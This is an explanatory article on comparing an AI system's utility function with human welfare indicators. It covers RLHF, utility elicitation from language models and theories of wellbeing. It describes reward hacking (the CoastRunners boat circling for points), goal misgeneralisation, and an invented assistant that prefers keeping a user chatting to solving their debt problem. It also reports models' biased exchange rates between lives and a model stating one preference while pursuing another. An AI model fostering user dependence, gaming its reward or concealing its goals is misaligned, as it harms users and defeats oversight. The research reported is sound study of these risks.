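# Comparing an AI system's utility function with indicators of human welfare

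## The two things being compared

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. AI researchers use utility functions to describe artificial systems because a system that reliably steers towards some outcomes and away from others acts as if it were maximising a utility function. Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Comparing the two means asking whether people fare well in the outcomes that rank high in an AI system's utility function.

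Researchers cannot directly observe an AI system's utility function or human welfare. Today's AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and their developers do not write a utility function into them, so researchers have to reconstruct one from what a system does. For welfare, researchers rely on indicators, observable quantities that they take as signs of it, such as a 0 to 10 answer about satisfaction with life, a stated preference or a rating. The comparison is therefore between two reconstructions, either of which may be wrong.

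The better a system is at getting what it pursues, the more damage a mismatch does. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) recounts an example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An agent rewarded in training for a high score went round in circles, scoring well but never finishing the race. The score was a proxy, a measurable quantity optimised in place of what is wanted.

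### An invented example

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect people to use AI assistants as counsellors and companions, and warn against relationships that rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". The example below, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate that worry. A person with a problem, such as debt or bad sleep, uses an AI assistant for a month. The month can end in four ways.

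| Outcome | What happens | AI utility | User's life satisfaction (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Problem solved, user stops using the assistant | 2 | 7 |
| B | Problem solved, user stays | 6 | 7 |
| C | Problem unsolved, long pleasant chats | 10 | 6 |
| D | Problem unsolved, user leaves | 0 | 3 |

The system prefers C, while the user's answers favour A and B. "Prefers" here means only that the system picks C when C is available, and implies nothing about feelings. The system is not hostile to the user. D ranks last in both columns, and a system with these utilities would choose solving the problem over losing the user with the problem unsolved. Someone who tested it only on users at risk of leaving in frustration would see it help them and might conclude that its utility function was fine.

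### Reward, return, policy and internal objective

Training is the obvious place to look for the utility column. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. In each situation, it takes an action and receives a score. The reward function is the rule that assigns these scores. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation, usually by giving a probability to each available action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One possible policy switches the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

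Training aims at the return, which is the discounted total reward:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 at each of three steps has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Most tasks involve chance, so the training process searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over possible runs weighted by their probability. Because the return gives every complete run a number, it is a utility function with whole runs as its outcomes. The designers chose this function, perhaps without noticing everything it implied.

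A trained system's internal objective is whatever it actually pursues, which may not be the return. Policy, return and internal objective do not always determine one another. Training seldom finds the best possible policy, so a system may pursue the return and still earn less of it than it could. Different policies can earn the same return. For example, a thermostat that holds the room at 69°F does as well as one that holds it at 71°F. A single policy can also fit more than one objective throughout training.

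That last possibility has occurred in experiments. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but headed for the end of the level. The reward was correct, but it could not distinguish "collect the coin" from "go to the end of the level" because both goals had required the same actions throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a worse failure. An agent had to visit spheres in a certain order and trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order, so it could earn reward by following the bot. When the researchers replaced the bot with an "anti-expert", the agent followed that too, even though it could observe its own past reward. It accumulated a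 large negative reward, when doing nothing would usually have earned it 0 or 1.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this failure, goal misgeneralisation, from goal misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. A system can have both problems, and either could explain the utility column in the example. The developer may have rewarded minutes of conversation. Or the developer may have rewarded solved problems, but the users whose problems were solved in training also chatted longest, and the system learned to pursue long conversations instead.

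We can describe any system, even a stone, as if it maximises a utility function, by assigning 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. For this reason, AI safety researchers have argued over how much it explains to describe a system this way. The description is informative only when a function fitted to some of a system's choices also predicts choices that weren't used to fit it.

### What the numbers mean

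In the table, the system's utility for outcome B is 6. The meaning of that number depends on the kind of preferences it represents.

Suppose we know only that the order is C, B, A, D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out when numbers can represent such an order. The preferences must be complete, which means that the chooser either prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, which means that if the chooser ranks y at least as high as x, and z at least as high as y, they also rank z at least as high as x. For a finite set of outcomes, a utility function exists exactly when both conditions hold. If preferences are judgements, completeness is easy to doubt, since a person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach sixty. If preferences are just choices,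 a chooser who has to pick always satisfies completeness, and this includes a language model that must name an option.

Numbers that represent only an order are ordinal, and any change that preserves the order gives an equally good set. The table assigns 0, 2, 6 and 10 to D, A, B and C, but 0, 8, 9 and 10 would describe the system equally well. Averages of such numbers are meaningless. A coin toss between C and D averages 5 under both sets, which is higher than A's value in the table (2) but lower than its value in the second set (8).

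Gambles show the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, which the order leaves out. If the worst outcome, D, has utility 0 and the best, C, has utility 1, then the utility of B is the probability p at which the system is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and D otherwise. In the example, the system is indifferent at p = 0.6 for B and at p = 0.2 for A. The table shows all the utilities multiplied by ten.

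John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in the 1940s, worked out when this procedure gives a consistent answer. They required preferences over gambles to be complete and transitive and added two further axioms:

- Continuity: if y ranks between x and z, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y.
- Independence: if y is at least as good as x, then replacing x with y inside a gamble, and leaving the rest of the gamble alone, never makes the gamble worse.

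Their theorem states that a chooser satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function U. The chooser's preferences determine U except for its scale and zero point. If U describes the preferences, so does aU + b for any b and any a > 0, and no other function does.

Such numbers are cardinal, which means that the sizes of the differences between them are meaningful, at least relative to one another. In the example, the step from A to B equals the step from B to C, and each is twice the step from D to A, whatever a and b are. The levels themselves have no meaning. Multiplying the system's utilities by 0.4 and adding 3 gives A, B, C and D values of 3.8, 5.4, 7 and 3. The AI column now runs from 3 to 7, as the life-satisfaction column does, but the system has not changed, so C's new 7 is not equal in any sense to the user's 7 for A. The Stanford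 Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with two people who agree about every gamble. For one of them the options might range from torment to a dream come true, and for the other from bad to quite bad, but their preferences would not reveal this difference.

People do not reliably satisfy the axioms. In a well-known case due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both sides, so the pattern violates independence and no utility function reproduces it. Philosophers dispute whether the people or the axiom is at fault. Either way, a cardinal utility function exists only for a chooser who is consistent enough, so researchers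 who fit utilities to language models have to check for that consistency.

### Noisy choices and learning from them

Real choosers also waver, and give different answers to the same question on different days. The usual way to allow for this is the logistic choice model, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(U(x) − U(y))))

P(x over y) is the probability that the chooser picks x when the alternative is y. The positive number β sets how closely choices follow utility. As β increases from near 0, the chooser goes from picking almost at random to nearly always picking the option with higher utility. At β = 0.5, the system in the example picks C over B 88% of the time and A over D 73% of the time.

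The formula uses only differences in utility, so, as Lambert notes, adding a constant to every utility changes no probability. Doubling every utility and halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Choice frequencies therefore determine U only up to a choice of scale and zero point, as gambles do. But inferring the sizes of utility differences from choice frequencies requires a different assumption, that a chooser slips less often when the gap between the options is wider. If slips come from inattention and are equally likely whatever the gap, the fitted sizes will be misleading. No theorem guarantees that they match the sizes a series of gambles would have given.

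The logistic model is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on a reward function learned from human comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function so that the logistic formula, applied to each clip's total reward, predicted the answers. At the same time, they trained a policy to maximise the fitted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. They also assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. In the version for language models, as Lambert describes it, developers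 first teach a model to answer questions, then fit a reward model to people's comparisons of its answers, and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the model's answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. The reward model usually gives one score to a whole answer, without discounting, so the return is that score. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes, for example, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

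The fitted reward function is only a rough description of the raters' preferences. It is not the same thing as the internal objective of the model trained on it, for the reasons shown in the coin game, or the users' welfare. Raters compare the answers they are shown, and Lambert lists length and flattery among the things that influence them. A rater could give every chat in outcome C a high score even though the user's debt goes unpaid all month.

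### Three accounts of welfare

The choice of welfare indicators depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as what is good for a person in itself and not merely as a means, and distinguishes it from moral and aesthetic value. For example, giving money away may be morally good without being good for the giver. Philosophers mostly favor one of three accounts of welfare, and researchers need different evidence for each.

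Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. If that is right, the relevant evidence is how people feel from moment to moment, how intensely, and for how long. C might do well by this measure, since the chats are pleasant. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, without their being able to tell that the experiences were unreal. Most people who reject the machine think a life on it lacks something other than pleasure. Hedonists can answer that a habit of valuing real activities for their own sake brings more pleasure in the long run, so we would expect people to reject the machine even if hedonism were true.

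Desire theories hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants, so the relevant evidence is choices and stated preferences. This appealed to economists because choices can be observed, whereas pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people. This is how "utility function" came to sound like a measure of welfare. But people can acquire desires that do them no good. Derek Parfit imagined a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, and suffering if the craving goes unmet. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, the addict gains each time the craving is met. Outcome C is somewhat similar if the assistant produces the wish for another chat that it then satisfies. Desire theorists can reply that the desires that matter most are those about one's life as a whole, or those a person would have with full information, but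 then the evidence is no longer what the user did last night. Choices also reflect more than the chooser's own good, as when someone gives up a holiday to look after a parent.

Objective list theories name several goods, such as knowledge, friendship and autonomy, that benefit a person whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. The evidence for welfare is then facts about the user's life, such as whether the problem went away and whether the user still sees friends. If autonomy is on the list, A might even rank above B, although the user reports 7 for both. Critics find it élitist to tell people that something is good for them when they neither enjoy it nor want it. Some theorists partly accept this objection and count a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

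Life satisfaction, the indicator in the table, does not fit neatly into any of the three. Some philosophers treat it as a kind of desire theory, about how people want their lives as a whole to go, while a hedonist would accept it as a rough summary of feelings. Measuring it with survey scales adds further problems. People might also want AI to serve things other than welfare. A system could match welfare perfectly and still override its user's instructions. Gabriel distinguishes aligning a system with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and points out that rights limit what anyone may do to a person, even for a larger total of good.

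### The steps of the comparison

The work runs in the following order, and an error at one step carries into all the steps after it.

1. Obtain a utility function for the AI system, from its reward function, its behaviour or its choices between described outcomes. In the example this yields the 2, 6, 10 and 0.
2. Choose a welfare indicator and find out what its numbers mean, for instance whether going from 3 to 4 is as large a gain as going from 6 to 7.
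3. Infer what people want from what they choose, with allowance for mistakes. A user who comes back every evening may want the chats, or may still be hoping for a solution.
4. Match the concepts on the two sides, so that "problem solved" in the system's model of the world covers the same cases as it does for the user.
5. Allow for what people cannot see. A user who wrongly believes that the debt is gone may also answer 7.
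6. Compare the numbers, using a measure whose verdict does not change when someone rescales the utilities.
7. Test whether the match survives once the system optimises hard for its objective.
8. Check the deployed system against the lives of the people who use it.

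## Obtaining a utility function from an AI system

The invented example assumed utilities of 2, 6, 10 and 0 for the assistant. For a real system, researchers can estimate the utility function from the reward its developers used in training, its answers when asked to choose between described outcomes, the activity inside its network, or its behaviour on ordinary tasks. These sources can give different results for the same system.

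Developers can compute the training reward for any answer, and they know that it shaped the system. But the agent in the coin game showed that a trained system can pursue something other than its reward, and Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, warn against confusing the reward models used in RLHF with a language model's own values. A reward model also scores answers, whereas a comparison with welfare needs scores for outcomes such as "problem solved, user stays". To score an outcome, a developer would have to find out which conversations lead to it and average their scores. If sympathetic answers score highly, the averages could favour B or C, depending on what users do after reading them.

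Asking the system to choose between described outcomes avoids this difficulty, because the questions can be about the outcomes themselves. The method also requires few resources and works on any model that answers questions, including models whose internals are secret. Its weakness is that the answers have no consequences. An assistant trained to sound helpful might pick A over C whenever a researcher asks, but still steer its users towards C.

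The network's internal activity might reveal an objective that the system's answers leave out, if researchers knew what to look for. Behaviour is closest to what matters for users, because what the system does affects them. But many different goals can fit the same behaviour, and a bad result may come from a lack of ability as easily as from a different goal.

### Fitting utilities to stated choices

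Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and asked which of the two states of the world the model would prefer, requiring it to reply "A" or "B".

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. To save queries, the researchers began with a random selection of pairs, fitted provisional utilities, and then chose further pairs whose outcomes had similar provisional utilities and had appeared in few questions so far. The conference version of *Utility Engineering* used 8,965 pairs and collected twenty answers to each, ten with the outcomes in each order.

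Asking in both orders is important because models often favour a letter. When the choice was between $3,000 and a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues therefore interpret answering "A" in both orders as indifference, which the question gives the model no other way to express. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 preference. The fitted utilities predicted models' other choices much better with this averaging than without it, which supports the interpretation, at least for options that are nearly tied.

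The next step turns the answers into utilities. The researchers used a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which is a close relative of the logistic model. It supposes that the utility of an outcome o varies from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

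Here Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. If C has a mean of 10, B has a mean of 6, and both have a variance of 9, the fraction is 4/√18, or 0.94, and the AI system would pick C 83% of the time. If both variances were 36, it would pick C only 68% of the time. Unlike a logistic model with a single β, this model allows choices to be less consistent for some outcomes than for others. To fit it, researchers search for the 500 means and 500 variances that best reproduce the observed answers, and use the means as the utilities. As with the logistic model, the answers determine these utilities only up to a choice of scale and zero point.

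This procedure produces 500 utilities from any set of answers, even random ones, so the researchers tested whether the utilities predicted answers left out of the fitting. GPT-4o's utilities predicted its preferred option in 92.0% of the held-out pairs. Utilities fitted to coin-flip answers were 50.3% accurate. Accuracy tended to be higher for models with better scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, cycles occurred in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pair.

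These tests mostly check the order in which a model ranks outcomes. To check the sizes of the gaps as well, Mazeika and colleagues included gambles among the options, for example a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of −1, the gamble should have a utility of 0. The average error shrank as models became more capable, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of learning that a Democrat had won the 2028 presidential election should be an average over the possible candidates, weighted by how likely the model thinks each is to have won. These results give some reason to treat the more capable models' elicited utilities as roughly cardinal.

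To test whether superficial changes affected the utilities, the researchers also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated computer code. The utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across all these versions.

### Exchange rates

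The best-known results of the study concern trade-offs between groups of people. Mazeika and colleagues elicited utilities for outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve for each X:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

"Utility Engineering" calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as a given number of units of another. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

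Suppose, using invented values of a and b, that the curve for lives saved is 0.5 ln(N) + 0.2 in country P and 0.5 ln(N) − 0.6 in country Q. Saving ten people in P has a utility of 0.5 × 2.303 + 0.2 = 1.35. Saving M people in Q has the same utility when 0.5 ln(M) − 0.6 = 1.35, which gives ln(M) = 3.90 and M ≈ 50. The exchange rate is therefore about five lives in Q for one in P.

This rate is very sensitive to small errors. If b for country Q were −0.95 instead of −0.6, the rate would double to ten to one. That shift of 0.35 is only around 6% of the range of fitted utilities in the study, which ran from about −3 to 3. If the two countries also had different values of a, the rate would vary with the number of lives. With a = 0.6 for Q and the original b, ten lives in P would equal about 26 in Q, but a hundred would equal about 176, so the rate would fall from 2.6 to less than 1.8. Mazeika and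 colleagues combined comparisons in both directions to get one figure, and dropped goods whose utilities did not fit the curve well.

Because the fitted curve is logarithmic, each doubling of lives saved adds the same amount of utility, so going from one life to two counts as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Few people would defend this as a way to value lives. The pattern could reflect how language models handle numbers in a quick comparison, which is a reason not to treat the curve as a considered judgement.

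The question is also ambiguous. It presents each outcome as an observation about the state of the world, and news that someone has been saved from an illness also implies that the person was ill. A model might rank one rescue below another because the news suggests that a disease has spread to a country where it was rare. This objection is weaker for terminal illness in general, which occurs everywhere, than for a disease such as malaria. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Their questions don't specify a common starting point, so a model that treats cancer as already cured might assign a low utility to news of a cure. They found little sign that this distorted results in practice, but the utilities of different models are not perfectly comparable. A comparison with human welfare has the same problem whenever the model's starting point differs from the user's.

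### Looking inside the model

When a language model reads a description of an outcome, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to estimate each outcome's Thurstonian mean and variance from the activations, then used the estimates to predict the model's choices. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the probes did little better than chance. For one with 70 billion, they were almost as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

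The larger model's activations therefore contain information about which outcomes it will pick, but the model may not use this information when it chooses. A description of a child's recovery differs from a description of an asteroid impact in many ways, including how pleasant the words are, and a probe can pick up anything that correlates with the utilities. To show that the model uses the information, researchers would have to alter it in the activations and see whether the choices change as predicted.

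The probes are also limited in their ability to detect concealed goals. The researchers trained them on utilities fitted to the model's answers, so they can only find a signal that matches those answers. If a model answered that it preferred A while pursuing C, the probes would be trained to find the preference for A. Finding C would require examples of the model acting on it, or some idea of what it was.

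Training shapes the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, as it does the model's other outputs, and a model can reach a choice without writing down what led to it. Reading this reasoning may therefore not show how the model chose, even if it seems simpler than examining its internals.

### Are the fitted utilities objectives?

A utility function that predicts answers to one type of question may predict little else about the system's behavior. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this by asking models questions without listed options, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They separately elicited the models' utilities for the possible answers. More capable models named their highest-utility option more often, and the largest did so in just over 60% of their answers.

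That is far too often to be luck when there are many paintings to choose from, but the top-ranked option still lost in more than a third of cases. Both halves of the test also consist of answers to hypothetical questions, and nothing in the question suggests that a painting is really in danger. Agreement between the two halves shows that the preferences do not depend on the A-or-B format, but it does not show whether they hold when the model is doing a job.

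In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) elicited utilities from seven language models in four domains: lives saved by religion, animals saved by species, lives saved by country, and political policies. The Thurstonian model predicted preferences on held-out pairs with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. To test directly whether these preferences acted as incentives, they then gave the language models four writing tasks: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

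For each comparison, the model wrote two entries, one in response to a prompt promising an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and the other in response to a prompt promising an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without knowing what either prompt had promised. Over 8,400 comparisons, ignoring ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

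A result at chance could mean that the judges were unable to tell good work from bad, or that the models always write equally well. Zhou and Ackerman ruled out both by changing other parts of the prompt:

| Version tested | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model prefers | Promises an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Same prompt without the urging | 76.8% |
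| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises no outcome | 40.5% |

The last row shows that the promised outcome can affect how well models work. Their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful, even with outright refusals removed. But developers had probably trained all the models to avoid those harmful outcomes. The finer rankings that elicitation reveals, such as placing one nationality above another, had no such effect.

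Zhou and Ackerman also considered whether the preferred outcomes were not attractive enough. Wider gaps in utility did not produce more wins, as they should have if this were the explanation. The models also did no better on the essays when they could reason first. The request for effort had beaten the ordinary prompt, so the models were not already writing as well as they could, but the preferred outcomes did no better than the ordinary prompt.

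The experiment tests only whether preferences affect effort. A system could work equally hard for every prize and still favour its preferred outcome when its task is to choose between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman describe some evidence of this from an earlier study by Slama and colleagues (2026), which found that models' preferences predicted which donations they advised and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment may also have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction. To save money, Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models of the time.

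This suggests that the elicited utilities of the assistant in the example are better evidence about what it will advise than about how much effort it will make. If a user asks whether to see a debt counsellor or keep talking to the assistant, the assistant has to choose between actions that lead to A and C, and its elicited preference may well affect its advice. But the experiment gives no reason to expect the assistant to work harder on a repayment plan because it ranks A highly.

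### How stable the choices are

Elicited utilities are also less useful if they change with the wording of the question or the set of options offered. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied this with investment choices. They asked each of twelve models to choose among two or three portfolios by replying with a single letter. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk.

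For models with published weights, the researchers could calculate preferences from the model's scores instead of inferring them from repeated answers. A language model gives every possible next word or letter a score, called a logit, and the gap between two logits determines the odds between the two replies. At the standard setting, a gap of 1 in favour of "A" makes "A" about 2.7 times as likely as "B". If the logits are treated as utilities, this is exactly the logistic model with β = 1. The scores are exact, but they describe only how the model will reply, so they give no more direct access to an internal objective than the replies do.

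All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever there was one. Their choices were also largely transitive, with scores of at least 0.957 out of 1 for every model except Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 0.857. The researchers then fitted a utility function in which utility equals μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β now stands for aversion to risk. Every model was risk-averse, but β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011, which is enough to change some choices. For example, the estimates imply that, given a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30%, Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) would take the riskier portfolio and Mistral's Ministral 3 the safer one.

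The models did much worse on features that should make no difference. When the two options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one letter. This is harmless because either reply gives the same result. More seriously, adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the others changed the odds between the original two. The twelve models scored between 0.122 and 0.920 on a scale where 1 means the odds did not change. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's order of preference is fairly stable but its strength of preference is not.

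This undermines some uses of elicited utilities more than others. The order is enough to tell whether the assistant ranks C above A, and it is reliable provided the two aren't close. Measuring how much worse A is than C requires the sizes of the gaps, which can change when a third option appears, and real tasks seldom present exactly two options.

The method of correcting for position also affects the measured strength of a preference, even when it doesn't change which option the model prefers. Suppose the logit gap favours "A" by 3 when "A" labels the first option, and still favours "A" by 1 after the researcher swaps the options. Buchanan and Foster take half the difference between the two gaps, which gives a preference of 1 for the first option, and treat the remaining 2 as a preference for the letter. A preference of 1 corresponds to choosing the first option 73% of the time. Averaging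 the choice frequencies over the two orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, gives 61%.

Context can also change the order. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average language model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium option when a cue presented the purchase as pleasurable rather than practical. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account had the smallest. Human shoppers respond to such cues too, and some of the effect is reasonable. A treat and a routine purchase are different outcomes even if the product is the same, so a utility function can fit both choices if its outcomes include the purpose of the purchase. The effect of the gift card is harder to explain this way.

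The general principles a model endorses don't reliably predict its choices in particular cases. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about general principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then gave them concrete cases, such as a self-driving car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into someone else. For each principle, they measured the difference between how often the model endorsed it across ten paraphrases of the general question and how often it followed it in the concrete cases. On a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (complete reversal), the average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

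Not all of these differences are inconsistencies. In one version of the car example, swerving kills two people instead of one, and someone could accept one death to save five people but not accept two. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while in the matching cases the model plays a particular person and chooses. Its belief about what most people do does not have to determine that choice. Even so, the results are evidence against treating a system's description of its values as its utility function. Questions about specific outcomes are safer, especially when they are close to the system's real work.

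### Inferring goals from behaviour

The alternative is to fit preferences to what a system does in a task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two approaches using games in which a model's choices affect its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them, and an environmental outcome. The researchers fitted preferences to the models' answers in an elicitation exercise and used them to predict the outcome of each game's last round. They chose the last round because no rounds follow it, so a wrong prediction cannot come from misjudging how far ahead the model plans.

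The predictions differed from the observed results, most consistently for the model's own payoff. The consequences for the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model. This matters for a comparison with welfare because a system's interests would be most likely to conflict with a user's over the system's own payoff. If elicitation is least reliable for that payoff, it could misjudge the assistant's preference for C, which keeps the user talking, even if it gets the assistant's other preferences right.

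Inferring what an assistant wants from its behaviour requires assumptions about its ability. If the assistant fails to solve the user's debt problem, an observer who assumes perfect competence will conclude that it did not want to, while one who allows for mistakes might conclude that it tried and failed. The paper's title reflects this difficulty, since observers have to model preferences and imperfect decision-making together. The final round removes the need to estimate planning, but most of an assistant's work involves planning over many steps. Developers can reduce the ambiguity by creating situations where the candidate goals lead to different actions, all of them easy to take. For example, they could compare how often the assistant suggests ending a conversation once the problem is solved with how often it introduces a new topic.

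### The dispute over whether language models have utilities

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Zhou and Ackerman conclude that elicitation does not find desires that motivate behaviour. This disagreement is partly about words. *Utility Engineering* uses "utility" in the technical sense of numbers that represent preferences, and by that standard the held-out predictions are good evidence. The capable models' choices between outcomes follow a largely consistent order, which random answers would not. Zhou and Ackerman reproduced this result, but they object to inferring from a consistent order that the system has a goal it works towards.

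Some evidence suggests that the order comes from the text the models learned from. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different developers' models became more similar as the models became more capable, and they suggest overlapping training data as the cause. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later also followed a human pattern. The researchers offered it $1,000 immediately or a different sum after one to sixty months. A hyperbolic curve, in which patience increases with the delay, fitted the results much better than the constant discount rate used in a training return. One would expect this if the model had picked up human attitudes to money from human writing, though it doesn't directly contradict the training return, which discounts steps of a task rather than months.

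Preferences learned from text can still do harm. If a hospital used a language model to rank patients, a bias against one nationality would harm those patients whether or not the model had goals of its own. Where the preferences came from matters more when predicting the behaviour of systems that act over long periods, because a system can reproduce human judgements when asked without acting to bring about the outcomes they favour.

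There is also a theoretical argument that advanced systems will have utility functions in the stronger sense, whatever today's models are like. An agent with cyclic preferences might pay to swap x for y, y for z, and z for x, and end up where it started with less money. According to the argument, theorems show that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility risks such losses, and advanced agents will avoid them, so they will act as expected-utility maximisers. The Effective Altruism Forum post *There are no coherence theorems* sets out this argument to dispute it.

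One weak point is the assumption of completeness. An agent may have no preference between two options without being exactly indifferent, so that slightly improving one of them does not make the agent prefer it. Such an agent has no utility function, but it can avoid the losses by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse. The forced-choice method would never detect this because it requires an answer to every question. The averaged 50–50 answers that Mazeika and colleagues treat as indifference could also be missing preferences. Slightly improving one option would help distinguish indifference from a missing preference, since true indifference should then become a clear preference.

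Researchers can also test their methods on preferences they have trained into a model. Buchanan and Foster trained a Llama model towards two levels of risk aversion, one close to zero and one higher, and its later choices closely matched both targets. Mazeika and colleagues trained another Llama model to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but only 30.0% of its free-form answers named its highest-utility option, down slightly from 36.6% before the training. Both teams trained the model on choices and then measured choices of the same kind. A harder test would be to train a goal into a model through ordinary tasks and see whether analysts who did not know the goal could recover it from the model's answers, activations or behaviour.

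## Choosing and reading a welfare indicator

The comparison also needs numbers for how people fare. In the example, these were answers to a life-satisfaction question, but a different indicator might rank the four outcomes differently. Even if life satisfaction is the right indicator, the steps on its scale may be unequal, and two equally satisfied people may give different answers, such as 6 and 7.

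### Kinds of indicator

Governments increasingly ask people about their lives in official surveys. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, first issued guidelines for these questions in 2013. The updated edition, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), separates three things people can report: how they judge their lives, how they feel, and whether they find what they do worthwhile.

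Life satisfaction is the most common measure of how people judge their lives. Respondents rate how satisfied they are overall, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries included the question in national surveys. It takes seconds to answer, and respondents decide for themselves how much debt, sleep and friendship matter. The measure is therefore good at picking up the combined effect of changes in several parts of life, but a single answer does not show which part has changed. Answers also depend on the setting. People report higher wellbeing by phone than in person, and usually lower wellbeing online. The OECD advises against asking just after questions about income, employment or anything else that might stir strong feelings. By the same reasoning, asking users about their lives at the end of a pleasant chat with an AI assistant would be a poor way to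 measure the assistant's effects.

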